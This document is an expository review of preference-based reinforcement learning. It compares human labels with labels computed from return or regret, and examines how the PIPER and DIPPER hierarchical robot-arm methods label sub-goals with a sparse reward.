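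How often people's labels match the scripted teacher's may depend heavily on what people are told. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), researchers taught some participants the scripted teacher's rule, which is to prefer the clip with more total reward, and gave a control group no rule. The trained group's labels matched the rule notably more often. A match of 0.75 therefore reflects both the task and its instructions, and better instructions might have raised the 0.58 on running.

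Some studies go further and show people the reward itself. In *Residual Reward Models*, five volunteers judged clips of a robot arm opening a window, with each clip's total reward printed above it as a guide for close calls. Even so, in pairs like the paper's example, most of them preferred the clip with the lower total because the higher-scoring movement looked clumsy or indirect. The paper doesn't report how often this happened. Any match rate from such an interface would be hard to interpret anyway, because people could see which clip had the higher total.

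*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* supports the finding that labels can differ a good deal and still train similar policies. Eight participants rated single clips instead of comparing pairs, on a simulated reaching arm, a one-legged hopper or both. They used from 4 to 12 grades and often gave different grades to clips with similar returns, which never happens with simulated ratings. Yet policies trained on their ratings did only slightly worse than policies trained on simulated ones. The clips came from a fixed set, so the study had no late rounds in which a gap like the walker's could appear. It also scored policies on the task reward.

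In *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025) did not use the task reward to judge the policy they trained on human preferences. They taught a small drone to fly continuous vertical loops. Their reward favoured speed along a circle and penalised jerky commands and drifting out of the circle's plane. One person labelled 1,000 pairs of 1.25-second clips, and the whole process, including training, took 4 hours and 43 minutes. That person had also designed the reward, so ignorance of the task can't explain any differences between the labels and the reward.

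The two sets of labels still differed a lot. The annotator called 76 pairs ties, while the reward produced none. On the remaining 924 pairs, their labels matched 60.7% of the time. Counting ties as mismatches, as in the walker study, lowers agreement to 56.1%, slightly below the crowd's match on running. Merk and colleagues blame the reward, which misses the smoothness and timing of a whole manoeuvre. They also admit that a viewer can't see some of what the reward measures, such as how fast the drone is rotating. Because a single annotator labelled each pair only once, some of the disagreement could be due to inconsistency.

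The annotator's judgment, not the reward, then determined which version of the human-trained policy to fly. Human and computed labels both produced policies that performed the loops on a real 220-gram drone, but Merk and colleagues did not ask independent viewers which policies flew them better.

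## The delivery grid: whether people judge reward so far or future prospects

The drone annotator may have disagreed with the reward because the reward left something out. But even when the reward is exactly right, a scripted teacher can give labels that people would reject, because it counts only the reward earned during a segment and ignores where the segment ended.

Suppose a delivery van loses 1 point for every step until it reaches its goal. Two three-step segments start four steps from the goal. In one, the van drives straight towards the goal and ends one step away, while in the other it drives in the opposite direction and ends seven steps away. Both segments earn −3, so the scripted teacher records a tie, though most viewers would presumably choose the van that has nearly arrived. The tie arises because the teacher compares only the reward earned within each segment, not the steps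 that remain. The reward itself is fine, since a van that maximised it over a whole trip would take the shortest route.

Knox and colleagues, in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed comparing segments by regret instead, which is the value a segment loses against the best possible behaviour. Write $V^*(s)$ for the optimal value of a state, meaning the total reward that the best policy would collect from there on. If nothing in the task is random, a segment with return $R$ has

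$$\text{regret} = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \left[R + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\right]$$

A segment's regret is the best total reward available when it began minus the best total still possible when it ended, counting the reward collected during the segment. Both vans start four steps from the goal, where the optimal value is −4, and both collect −3 during the segment. The van that ends one step away has a regret of −4 − (−3 − 1) = 0, and the van that ends seven steps away has a regret of −4 − (−3 − 7) = 6. A judge who follows the Bradley-Terry formula with negative regret in place of return chooses the first van 99.8% of the time.

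When outcomes are partly random, the general formula judges the decision and leaves out the luck:

$$\text{regret} = \sum_t \left[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

$Q^*(s,a)$ is the expected total reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and behaving optimally afterwards, and $V^*(s)$ is the expected total reward from behaving optimally from $s$ onwards. The difference $Q^* - V^*$ is the action's optimal advantage, which is zero for the best action and negative for any other. Buying a winning lottery ticket has a high return, but it still has positive regret if the ticket was a bad bet.

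### Fifty people and a van

Knox and colleagues built a delivery game on a 10-by-10 grid to test the two rules on people. The van gains 50 for reaching its destination and loses 50 for hitting a sheep, and either event ends the trip. It loses 1 for each move on ordinary road and 2 for each move on brick. A coin adds 1 and a roadblock subtracts 1.

The researchers recruited 143 people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and described the rewards to them as dollar amounts. Participants drove the van on practice maps and then on the test map, and judged 40 to 50 pairs of three-step segments. The researchers discarded 58 people who scored poorly on a comprehension quiz and another 35 who had ever preferred hitting a sheep, which left 50 people and 1,812 labels. Since these people had shown that they understood the reward, any mismatch between their labels and return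 probably reflects how they applied the reward rather than a different goal.

The table shows how well each rule predicted people's choices, measured by the cross-entropy loss used to train reward models. The last column converts the loss into the typical probability that the rule gave to the answer people chose.

| Rule | Loss | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | 0.69 | 50% |
| Return | 0.62 | 54% |
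| Regret | 0.57 | 56% |
| Return, start value and end value, with fitted weights | 0.55 | 58% |

Regret predicted people's preferences better than return did, but neither predicted them well. The researchers deliberately included many pairs on which the two rules favour different segments, so the gap would probably be smaller on randomly chosen pairs. But they also designed the grid so that the best route is hard to see from most positions, which puts regret at a disadvantage.

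The fitted weights are more informative than a comparison of how well the two rules fit. With the weight on return set to 1, the value of the end state had a weight of 0.94 and the value of the start state had a weight of −0.53. Both weights would be 0 if people judged by return alone, and 1 and −1 if they judged by regret. People counted where the van ended up almost as much as what it had earned, but only partly allowed for how good its starting position was. Kim and colleagues' human teachers judged prospects in a similar way when they looked at which way the AntMaze ant was heading.

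### What unlimited labels could teach

Knox and colleagues then examined theoretically whether a rule is identifiable. A rule is identifiable if infinitely many labels on every possible pair of segments of a fixed length are always enough to recover a reward with the same optimal policies as the original.

They proved that regret is identifiable. A segment has zero regret only if every action in it is optimal, so the highest-ranked segments reveal the optimal actions in every state. The proof allows for noisy labels, as long as the segment with lower regret wins more than half the time. It also assumes that judges follow regret exactly and that the learner finds the best fit among all possible rewards, so the result may not hold for a few hundred labels from real people.

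Return can fail this test even with a judge who never makes a mistake, such as the scripted teacher. Suppose a safe action earns 0, and a risky one has an even chance of losing 10 or winning a prize. The risk is worth taking if the prize is 11 but not if it is 9. The scripted teacher gives the same labels either way, because in both cases winning is better than playing safe, which is better than losing. A judge who followed the Bradley-Terry formula would reveal the size of the prize through how often they chose the winning segment.

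Labels computed from return can also fail in any task that ends when the agent succeeds. Adding 2 to the reward for every step changes no label between equally long segments, with or without noise. But if the van then gains 1 per step instead of losing 1, it does best by never arriving. Labels from one-step segments also contain no information about how heavily a judge discounts later rewards, and discounting can change which policy is best.

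The problem with shifted rewards appeared in the human data too. Policies trained by fitting return to the first batch of labels did worse than moving at random. The researchers then collected labels on pairs in which only one segment finished the trip, or the two finished at different times. With those labels included, fitting return and fitting regret both always led to near-optimal driving when the training set had about 180 labels or more. With fewer than about 100 labels, fitting regret led to near-optimal driving more often.

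Computed labels showed a similar but modest difference. On 100 randomly generated grids, a program labelled pairs by either regret or return, and a learner fitted a reward using the same rule. With 30 labels, regret led to near-optimal policies on 83 grids and return on 73. With 3,000 labels, the counts were 96 and 91. Return usually works on small grids like these if there are enough labels, so the proofs are best read as a warning about particular tasks.

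### Teaching people to count

Researchers can also try to make people's labels fit a rule, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used the delivery game to test several ways of doing so in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. Some participants saw each segment's return or regret on screen. Others learned to calculate one of them, and some of these then judged a different game about a spaceship. Another group got only a reworded question. The table gives the share of labels that matched each rule, first for a control group and then for people steered towards that rule.

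| Method | Return: control / steered | Regret: control / steered |
|---|---|---|
| Number shown on screen | 49% / 75% | 56% / 76% |
| Training | 54% / 76% | 69% / 75% |
| Training, then a new game | 60% / 86% | 73% / 73% |
| Reworded question | 55% / 65% | 70% / 69% |

In all four control groups, people's preferences matched regret more often than return. Steering people towards return had a larger effect than steering them towards regret, partly because the match with return started lower and could rise further. Changing only the question, from which path people preferred to "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", raised the match with return by ten points. The groups were small, with about 40 people each for the on-screen numbers and nine or ten each for the other methods.

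People could follow the return rule without agreeing with it. After training in the delivery game, those taught that the better path is always the one with the higher score so far rated their agreement with that rule at 4.2 out of 7, while those taught the regret rule rated their agreement at 6.3. The return training raised the match rate by 22 points, but rewards fitted to those labels produced near-optimal driving less often than rewards fitted to the control group's labels. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the identifiability problem. Training people to imitate a scripted teacher can therefore make their labels more consistent but less useful, although the same return training improved the learned rewards in the spaceship game.

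One version of the delivery grid had tunnels that sent the van to random places, to test whether people judge the decision itself or where the van happens to end up. The control group's labels agreed with regret 66% of the time and with a rule based on actual outcomes plus future prospects 68% of the time, which is no real difference with ten people.

### Where return is still a fair stand-in

Return is easier to defend when people compare whole attempts. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) notes that the two rules give the same predictions if both segments start in the same state, run until the task ends and involve no randomness. The start values are then equal and the end values are zero, so only the returns can differ.

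*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) relies on this to justify its computed labels. It compares full trajectories by return but not short segments, on the grounds that return-based labels for short segments don't match human judgement. However, a label on a full trajectory doesn't show which part of it was good, so the learner has to infer that from many comparisons.

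Other researchers keep short segments and add to return only part of what regret adds. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) uses a "bootstrapped return", which is the reward so far plus the value the judge expects from the end state. It leaves out the start state's value, which people in the delivery study underweighted. *SP3O* (2026) also proposes a rule between return and regret, and argues that regret assumes judges know how every action changes the world. A person watching a clip may have only a rough idea of what happens next.

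*A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the argument to text. It argues that people judge an unfinished piece of reasoning by where they think it is likely to lead, even if it has earned no reward yet.

### What the judge thinks the agent can do

A person who imagines the rest of a trip has to guess how well the driver will drive. Regret assumes a perfect driver. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a long road inland. The cliff road is better for a car that never slips and worse for one that sometimes does. The paper's formula replaces the optimal advantage with $A^{\pi_{\text{belief}}}$, the advantage under the policy the judge believes the agent will follow, and adds it up over the actions.

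To test whether such beliefs affect labels, they recruited 259 people to compare clips of a simulated self-driving car. One group first watched a video of the car driving well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group saw neither. Everyone then judged 15 pairs of clips. Both clips in a pair showed legal driving on the same route, but in one the car drove faster and left less room for error. After attention checks and balancing, 138 people remained, 46 in each group.

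People who had seen the crash chose the cautious clips more often than people who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect size (Cliff's delta) was 0.31, which means that in random pairs with one person from each group, the person who had seen the crash would be the more cautious one 31 percentage points more often than the other person would. Neither group differed significantly from the control group.

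This is decent evidence that a short video can shift preferences, but weaker evidence that beliefs about the car caused the shift. Participants' beliefs did change, since they rated the car's driving lower in written comments after the crash video. But watching a crash could also make people care more about safety in general, and the study didn't separate the two explanations. The analysis also used only answers that people gave with extreme confidence, and the videos may have affected confidence as well.

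Dandekar and colleagues then used computed labels to test how a wrong belief about an agent's randomness affects the trained policy. The agent had to reach a goal on a 7-by-7 grid without stepping off a cliff, and it took a random action some fixed fraction of the time. A program labelled trajectories using an assumed value for that fraction. When the agent never moved at random, labels made with the correct assumption trained a policy with an average return of 7.9, against 3.5 when the program assumed that half the moves were random. When the agent did move at random half the time, the correct assumption led to an average return of −7.4, against −8.5 when the program assumed no random moves. The correct assumption gave the best result at three of the four noise levels they tried, but at 10% noise, assuming no random moves worked better.

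A label computed from optimal values can therefore be wrong for the robot that learns from it, as can a label from a person who overestimates the robot. Dandekar and colleagues suggest telling labellers about the agent's known limits or showing them its latest behaviour during training. The same issue arises when one policy picks sub-goals that another policy must reach.

### Computing regret requires a solved task

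A scripted teacher needs only the reward to compute return. To compute regret, it also needs $V^*$, the value of perfect play from the states in the segment. On a 100-cell grid, a program can find these values by repeatedly updating every cell until the values stop changing. A robot arm has too many possible states for that. Researchers would have to train a strong policy on the task reward and estimate the values from it, but then they would already have the policy that the labels were supposed to produce. That may be acceptable in a benchmark, but it doesn't help with a new task.

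The learner has a related problem, because the optimal values change each time it adjusts its estimate of the reward. Knox and colleagues avoided solving the grid again at every update by preparing policies for 70 other reward functions, estimating how much reward each policy would collect under the current estimate, and giving the most weight to those that would collect the most. This was slower than fitting return, and the loss kept spiking, so they saved the version with the lowest loss. A later method, contrastive preference learning, fits the policy directly to regret-based labels without a separate reward, but a scripted teacher still needs the optimal values to compute those labels.

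Ignoring the issue also has a drawback. If people judge by regret but the learner fits their labels with the return formula, it learns an estimate of the optimal advantage for each step and then treats that estimate as a reward.

In *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice*, Dong, He and colleagues (2026) train a transformer, the kind of neural network behind language models, to adapt to new tasks from preference labels alone. They stress that their method doesn't assume knowledge of the reward, the optimal policy or the advantage function. This can make the work look less demanding than it is, because in their experiments they compute the labels from a hidden reward. Labels on whole trajectories can depend on return, and labels on single steps can depend on which of two actions is better in that state.

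The learner does not need the hidden reward, but the program that writes the labels does. If "better" means better under optimal play afterwards, the program also needs the optimal values. It then simulates a judge who can see a move's consequences to the end of the task. The delivery-grid participants gave real weight to future prospects, but the regret rule's loss of 0.57 suggests that they were far less precise than such a judge.

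### Measuring how well a reward ranks behaviour

Engineers who write a reward can check it against a person's judgement before training anything on it. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose the trajectory alignment coefficient for this purpose. It compares a person's ranking of trajectories with the ranking by return:

$$\sigma = \frac{P-Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}$$

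$P$ is the number of pairs that the reward and the person rank the same way, and $Q$ is the number they rank in opposite ways. $X_0$ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and $Y_0$ is the number tied only in the person's ranking. The result ranges from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones.

In their example, a car earns 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A gamble with a 90% chance of a safe trip and a 10% chance of a crash is worth 4 on average, so ranking by average reward puts it above staying parked, but a person would probably put it below. The two rankings agree on the other five of the six pairs among these four options, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. Without ties, the coefficient is the label match rate rescaled to twice the rate minus 1, so a 75% match becomes 0.5.

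The coefficient works best on trajectories that start from the same state. Potential-based reward shaping adds reward for moving into more promising states and subtracts it for moving out of them. In a task that never ends, these changes cancel over a whole trajectory except for a term that depends on the starting state. Muslimani and colleagues proved that such shaping is guaranteed to leave the coefficient unchanged only if the trajectories in each pair have the same distribution of starting states.

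Over a short segment, the part of the bonus that depends on the final state doesn't cancel. In a task without randomness, if the bonus equals the change in $V^*$, a segment's shaped return is exactly its negative regret. A scripted teacher that sums this shaped reward would choose the van that ends one step from the goal, but someone would have to compute $V^*$ first.

In a test with 11 reinforcement learning practitioners, the coefficient helped them choose the better of two reward functions 93% of the time, up from 65% without it. But the "expert" ranking they were trying to match came from the task's own performance measure. The study therefore shows that practitioners can use the coefficient, but it does not show how well a reward function matches a real person's preferences.

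*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) used human preference labels. One of the researchers judged 148 pairs of clips from Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft between two flags. Eleven practitioners then tuned the eight weights of a reward to fit those judgements. Rewards from the six who saw the trajectory alignment coefficient trained agents that touched down on the pad 63% of the time, against 20% for the five who didn't. The difference was significant (p = 0.042) but uncertain. The 20% has a standard error of 20 points, which is what you would get if one person's reward always worked and the other four never did.

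The practitioners who saw the coefficient still adjusted their weights 44 times on average, so the researchers also turned it into a training loss, Soft-TAC. This loss limits how much any one label can contribute, so a label that strongly contradicts the reward model has less influence than under cross-entropy. In three simulated tasks, reward models trained with Soft-TAC did at least as well as those trained with cross-entropy. In the racing game Gran Turismo 7, the Soft-TAC models captured different driving styles more clearly. Muslimani and colleagues also prove that wrong labels don't change the best-fitting reward as long as fewer than half the labels on each pair are wrong. The proof applies in the limit where only the order of the returns counts and, like *RIME*'s label filter, assumes each pair has one right answer.

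## Robot arms whose sub-goals are ranked by sparse reward

Computing regret requires the value of optimal behaviour, which nobody knows for a new robot task. Two papers on simulated robot arms compute preference labels using only a test of whether the gripper, or the block it moves, is close enough to its target. Singh, Suttle and colleagues introduced this labelling rule in *PIPER* (2024) because they considered human labels impractical to collect. Singh, Chakraborty and colleagues reused it in a method called DIPPER, in *Direct Preference Optimization for Primitive-Enabled Hierarchical RL* (2026). The labels in both papers compare sequences of sub-goals, the intermediate positions a robot aims for on its way to the final goal.

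### Two policies and two difficulties

Both methods split control between two policies. The higher-level policy picks a sub-goal based on the current situation and the final goal. The lower-level policy then moves the joints for a fixed number of steps to try to reach it, after which the higher-level policy picks another. In the longest tasks, an attempt lasts 225 steps and each sub-goal gets 15, so the higher-level policy makes 15 choices instead of 225. Having fewer choices makes it easier to explore and to work out which ones affected the outcome.

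One difficulty, called non-stationarity, is that the lower-level policy keeps changing as it learns. Suppose that early in training the higher-level policy sets the sub-goal of moving a block to the far edge of the table, and the arm knocks the block over. The system records that this sub-goal led to a bad result. Later the arm can move the block there easily, but the stored experience still counts against the sub-goal.

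The other difficulty is that the arm can be given a sub-goal it can't reach in 15 steps. The lower-level policy then has only failures to learn from, and it learns little from them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that unreachable sub-goals are especially likely in unfamiliar situations. It adds that after a failed attempt, it is hard to tell whether the fault lies with the level that chose the goal or the level that failed to reach it.

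### The sparse label rule

PIPER deals with these problems by applying the usual preference-learning loop to the higher-level policy, except that a program provides the preference labels instead of a person. The reward model scores the higher-level policy's choice of sub-goals, and these scores replace the rewards stored with that policy's past experience.

To label a pair of attempts, the program checks the position reached at the end of each sub-goal's time. If $s_i$ is the position at the end of sub-goal $i$, $g^*$ is the final goal and $\epsilon$ is a small distance, the score for an attempt with $n$ sub-goals is

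$$R=\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i,\qquad r_i=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } \lVert s_i-g^*\rVert\le\epsilon\\ -1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The attempt with the higher total gets the preference label. Among successful attempts, this usually favours the one that arrived sooner.

This formula doesn't include the sub-goals. If the higher-level policy sets a sub-goal on the left and the arm drifts right onto the final goal, the label still credits the sub-goal on the left. A person who could see both the sub-goal and the movement might well judge that the sub-goal was a bad choice and the arm reached the final goal by luck.

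Early in training, nearly every attempt fails, so the rule has the same problem with ties as the scripted teacher for the mug robot. For example, if two attempts have four sub-goals each and neither is at the final goal at any of the four checks, both score −4 and the label is a tie.

PIPER avoids this problem with hindsight relabelling, which replaces the original goal with a place the arm reached. Suppose attempt A was in the left corner of the table at its second check, and attempt B never went there. With the left corner as the goal, A scores −1 + 0 − 1 − 1 = −3 and B still scores −4, so A is preferred. If the program picks a place that only B visited, B is preferred.

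Both labels are correct, but neither indicates which attempt came closer to solving the original task. From them, the reward model learns which choices lead to which places. It has to receive the goal as an input, or the two labels would contradict each other. The paper's formula for the new rewards lists only the state and the sub-goal, presumably for brevity.

Without hindsight relabelling, PIPER trained much more slowly on pushing a block and on picking one up and placing it. Relabelling helped only a little on a maze task and a kitchen task.

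Hindsight relabeling can't help until the block moves, because the goals in the block tasks are positions for the block, not the gripper. If two attempts start with the block in the same place and neither touches it, that place is the only available hindsight goal. Both attempts then score 0, so they tie again.

### A value term with a tiny weight

The sparse rule takes no account of whether the sub-goals were within reach, so PIPER adds a term for that. The lower-level policy loses 1 point per step until it reaches its sub-goal. Its value estimate $V^L(s,g)$ is therefore roughly minus the number of steps it expects to need from state $s$ to sub-goal $g$. The final label rule compares sums of

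$$r_i^{\text{total}} = r_i + \alpha V^L(s_{i-1},g_i)$$

where $s_{i-1}$ is the state in which the higher-level policy chose sub-goal $g_i$. The term plays the part that people's beliefs about the car's ability played in the driving study, except that here the estimate comes from the lower-level policy itself.

Singh and colleagues derive it by penalising the higher-level policy for deviating from a reference policy that gives easier sub-goals higher probability. With a penalty of strength $\beta$, the best higher-level policy chooses each sub-goal with probability proportional to $\exp((r+\alpha V^L)/\beta)$. Of two sub-goals with equal reward, this policy picks the easier one more often.

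The published values of $\alpha$ are very small. The last column of the table gives the most the whole value term could contribute to an attempt's total if the lower-level policy used every step without reaching any sub-goal.

| Task | Steps per attempt | Steps per sub-goal | Weight α | Largest possible contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move the gripper through a maze | 225 | 15 | 0.00001 | 0.002 |
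| Pick up a block and place it | 50 | 7 | 0.0001 | 0.005 |
| Push a block | 50 | 7 | 0.0001 | 0.005 |
| Fit a hollow block over a post | 100 | 10 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| Open a microwave in a kitchen | 225 | 15 | 0.000001 | 0.0002 |

Sparse totals are whole numbers, so two attempts with different totals differ by at least 1. At these weights, the value term can break ties but can't overturn a label that the sparse rule has already decided. Even if the value estimates were ten times larger because they covered more than the next sub-goal, the term would contribute at most 0.1.

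The step-count term breaks ties with full certainty, despite its weight of one ten-thousandth. Suppose two pick-and-place attempts tie at −4, and the lower-level policy's estimate is 4 steps for each sub-goal in the first and all 7 in the second. The totals become −4.0016 and −4.0028, so the program labels the first as better. In tasks with many ties, this term can decide a large share of the labels.

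Removing the term clearly hurt performance on pushing and pick-and-place but made only a slight difference on the other three tasks. This may be because ties over an untouched block are likely in those two tasks.

Singh and colleagues also report that performance suffers if the weight $\alpha$ is too small, which is harder to reconcile with the formula. Any positive weight breaks a tie in the same direction, so a weight of one millionth should produce the same labels as one of one ten-thousandth. The value term may also affect training outside the labels, or the differences may be noise, since each result comes from five training runs. Their finding that a very large weight leads to useless sub-goals is easier to explain, since the value term could then outweigh the sparse reward.

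### Training on comparisons without a reward model

DIPPER keeps the sparse rule but drops PIPER's reward model. It also starts from a more formal account of how the two levels depend on each other. The higher-level policy should collect as much reward as possible, subject to the condition that the lower-level policy does as well as any lower-level policy could on the sub-goals it receives. Enforcing this condition everywhere would be too expensive, so Singh and colleagues turn it into a penalty. Leaving out a bonus for varied choices, the objective is

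$$\max\ \mathbb{E}\sum_t \left[\, r(s_t,g_t,g^*) + \lambda\left(V^L(s_t,g_t)-V^L_*(s_t,g_t)\right)\right]$$

$V^L$ is the lower-level policy's current value for a sub-goal, and $V^L_*$ is the best value any lower-level policy could have. The difference $V^L - V^L_*$ is zero or negative, and it is most negative for sub-goals where the lower-level policy has the most left to learn.

DIPPER's penalty falls on sub-goals that the arm could learn to reach but hasn't yet. DIPPER describes the penalty as a way to keep sub-goals feasible, but it doesn't quite measure feasibility. The lower-level policy earns 1 for being at its sub-goal and 0 otherwise, so a position inside a wall has a current value of 0 and a best possible value of 0, and the penalty for choosing it is also 0. PIPER's term would penalize that position, because in PIPER the lower-level policy loses a point for every step it fails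 to reach its sub-goal.

To train on this objective, DIPPER uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that researchers developed for language models. Like An and colleagues' method, it trains the policy directly to favour the choices in the preferred attempt. With $\sigma$ for the function $1/(1+e^{-x})$ and $\Delta$ for the preferred attempt's total minus the rejected attempt's, the loss for a pair is

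$$L=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\,\Delta\log\pi^H-\lambda\,\Delta\left(V^L-V^L_*\right)\right)$$

Here $\log\pi^H$ is the log-probability that the higher-level policy gives to a sub-goal, summed over the attempt. The derivation requires a term for the starting situation to cancel, which happens only if both attempts have the same starting state and final goal. The simulator places blocks, goals and maze walls at random, so someone has to deliberately pair attempts that match.

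$V^L_*$ is unknown during training, so DIPPER replaces it with the value estimate after some extra updates. In practice, the penalty therefore depends on how much the estimate is still changing. An earlier version of the paper, posted by Singh, Chakraborty and colleagues in 2024, left out the current value $V^L$ and kept only the estimate of $V^L_*$. Taken literally, that formula would steer the higher-level policy away from sub-goals the arm can reach. Yet the same version reports that DIPPER chose reachable sub-goals, so either the code differed from the formula or the term had little effect.

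The program labelled about 10,000 pairs per task. Contractors needed four seconds per pair for short clips, so at that rate a person would take about 11 hours to label the pairs for each training run, and longer if they compared whole attempts. Using the program saves real work, but a funded project could pay people to do it.

The labels also contain less information than their number suggests. In the kitchen task, 450,000 steps make about 2,000 full-length attempts, each with a single total score, and all 10,000 labels are computed from those 2,000 scores. DIPPER's description of its labels doesn't include hindsight relabelling either, so a pair in which both attempts fail is a tie. The paper doesn't report how many labels were ties.

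### Do the labels depend on the lower level?

Both papers argue that preference labels fix non-stationarity because the labels don't depend on the lower-level policy. As stated, this is wrong, since the lower-level policy produced the positions that the rule checks. Singh and colleagues explain that the higher-level reward is unstable because it depends on the state reached, but a few pages later they say the labels are stable because the labels depend on "the reached states" and not on the lower-level policy's behaviour.

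For a given goal, the preference label on a recorded pair of attempts stays fixed, as does an ordinary reward once the system has stored it. In both cases, the link between a sub-goal and its result goes out of date. When the arm knocks over the block at the far edge of the table, the label and the stored reward both count against that sub-goal, and they are equally misleading once the arm has improved.

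In PIPER, even the recorded label for a tied pair can flip during training, because the final labeling rule includes $V^L$, which changes with every update of the lower-level policy. Singh and colleagues describe the reward model as non-stationary and use a slowly changing copy of it to stabilize training. Removing that copy made the results clearly worse.

Replacing the stored rewards can still help. PIPER scores old and new experience with the latest reward model, so the higher-level policy doesn't learn from a mixture of old and current rewards. Any benefit would come from the scores following the lower-level policy as it improves, but the stored record of where the arm ended up remains out of date. Rerunning stored sub-goals with the current lower-level policy and counting how many labels flip would show how serious this problem is, but neither paper does so.

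Other researchers have tried to fix the stored experience by changing its sub-goals. HIRO, a two-level method from 2018, replaces each stored sub-goal with one that would have led the current lower-level policy to make the same movements. Liu and Jing (2026), in *Hierarchical Time-Aware Bootstrapping for Off-Policy Subgoal Value Learning*, found that only 28% of the sub-goals survived such a correction in the systems they examined. The higher-level policy then gets no direct feedback on most of the choices it actually made. In one setting of their own method, on a reaching task with sparse reward, turning the correction off raised the success rate from 32% to 96%. PIPER avoids this problem by changing the rewards instead of the sub-goals.

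*S3* (July 2026) is more sceptical of hindsight methods in general. It argues that they make the lower-level policy look stable without making it stable. It proposes that the higher-level policy should learn to predict, roughly, what the lower-level policy will do, and earn extra reward on that basis.

The problem disappears if the lower level has nothing to learn. *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control* (2026) proves this for a system in which a fixed controller carries out every instruction, so the same sub-goal always has the same distribution of outcomes. But an engineer has to write a controller good enough for the task.

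### Where simpler methods won

RAPS, a baseline in the PIPER experiments, has a fixed lower level and chooses among hand-written movements. For the maze it needed only one movement, a straight line to the sub-goal. It beat PIPER and every other method on the maze but made no progress on the four harder tasks.

PIPER also did worse than ordinary single-level reinforcement learning with a carefully written dense reward on the maze and pushing tasks. It did better on pick-and-place and in the kitchen, where the dense-reward method failed completely. Singh and colleagues suggest that a good dense reward is hard to write for such tasks, though they also credit PIPER's other components. They report that PIPER had success rates above 50% on difficult tasks where most of the other methods made little progress.

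DIPPER has a similar record. Three other two-level methods, including RAPS, beat it on the maze, but it beat all three on pushing, pick-and-place and the kitchen. Singh and colleagues report an advantage of up to 40% but don't say whether they mean percentage points. DIPPER's absolute success rates are modest, staying below 50% on pushing and pick-and-place.

DIPPER also beat PIPER on all four tasks, but the researchers had first removed PIPER's hindsight relabelling to make the comparison fair. PIPER's experiments show that it needs hindsight relabelling most on pushing and pick-and-place. The result supports DPO over a reward model when neither has hindsight relabelling, but it does not show which complete method is better.

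Neither paper isolates the effect of turning rewards into preferences. A standard two-level system that trained directly on the sparse reward did much worse than both methods, but it also lacked the value term and, in PIPER's case, hindsight relabelling. Researchers could test this by adding these components to the standard system without the comparisons. If it then did as well as the two methods, the preference labels would be unnecessary.

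To test whether the sub-goals were reachable, Singh and colleagues measured the average distance between the position set by the higher-level policy and the position the arm reached. DIPPER kept this distance low on all four tasks. It also scored well on a second measure, the estimated value of the sub-goals under the lower-level policy.

A higher-level policy could do well on both measures by always choosing the arm's current position as the sub-goal. Something close to this happened when $\lambda$ was set too high, as the system kept choosing trivial sub-goals and never reached the final goal. Sub-goal distance is therefore useful only alongside the success rate. It is weak evidence about non-stationarity, because a small distance at one moment doesn't show that the lower-level policy has stopped changing.

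### The human comparison that is missing

PIPER compares its method with one baseline trained on human preference labels, PEBBLE, which is a standard single-level method for learning from preferences. PEBBLE did poorly on every task, and a reader could easily take this as evidence that computed labels are better.

But PIPER has two levels and the baseline with human labels has one. The researchers also gave a single-level PEBBLE computed labels and hindsight relabelling, and PIPER clearly beat that version too. Single-level learning therefore did worse than PIPER whether its labels were human or computed. The researchers didn't test a two-level system with human labels, which would settle the matter. The paper doesn't report how many people gave labels or how many labels they gave.

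DIPPER's experiments used no human preference labels. People and the program did not label the same pairs in either paper, so there is no match rate to compare with the 58% to 75% from the first round of the walking study. Researchers have since asked people to compare sub-goals directly, but in different systems.

On the harder tasks, meaning all but the maze, the lower-level policy also learned to imitate one human demonstration. The baselines had the same help, so the comparison is fair. But the demonstration shows a way to grasp the block or open the microwave, which the sparse reward can't supply. Computed labels worked without any human example only in the maze, where simpler methods performed better.

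Sparse reward was sufficient under fairly narrow conditions. Each goal was a position with a few coordinates, so a distance check captured all of it. Singh and colleagues warn that distances are much harder to use when goals are images. Any place the arm or block reached could serve as a practice goal, and in every task except the maze, the lower-level policy had a demonstration to copy. The researchers measured success with the same distance check that produced the labels.

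Theory offers some support for starting with tasks like these. *Sample Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Best Policy Identification* (2026) proves that two-level learning can work from limited experience under certain assumptions. In every known example that meets these assumptions, the best way to solve each sub-task always ends in one particular state. Reaching a fixed position comes close to this, unlike a sub-task such as "tidy the table".

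### The fast attempt that hits a wall

Singh and colleagues acknowledge the main gap in their labels. People may prefer safe paths that avoid hitting walls, and the sparse rule can't capture that preference.

An attempt at the maze with four sub-goals scores −1 − 1 + 0 + 0 = −2 if the arm cuts a corner, hits a wall, and is at the goal by the third check. It scores −3 if the arm goes around the wall and is at the goal only at the fourth check. The program therefore always ranks the attempt with the collision higher. The value term contributes at most about 0.002 on this task, which is too little to change the ranking. Most people would choose the slower attempt if the robot or the wall were expensive, but someone who only wanted a simulated arm to finish quickly might not.

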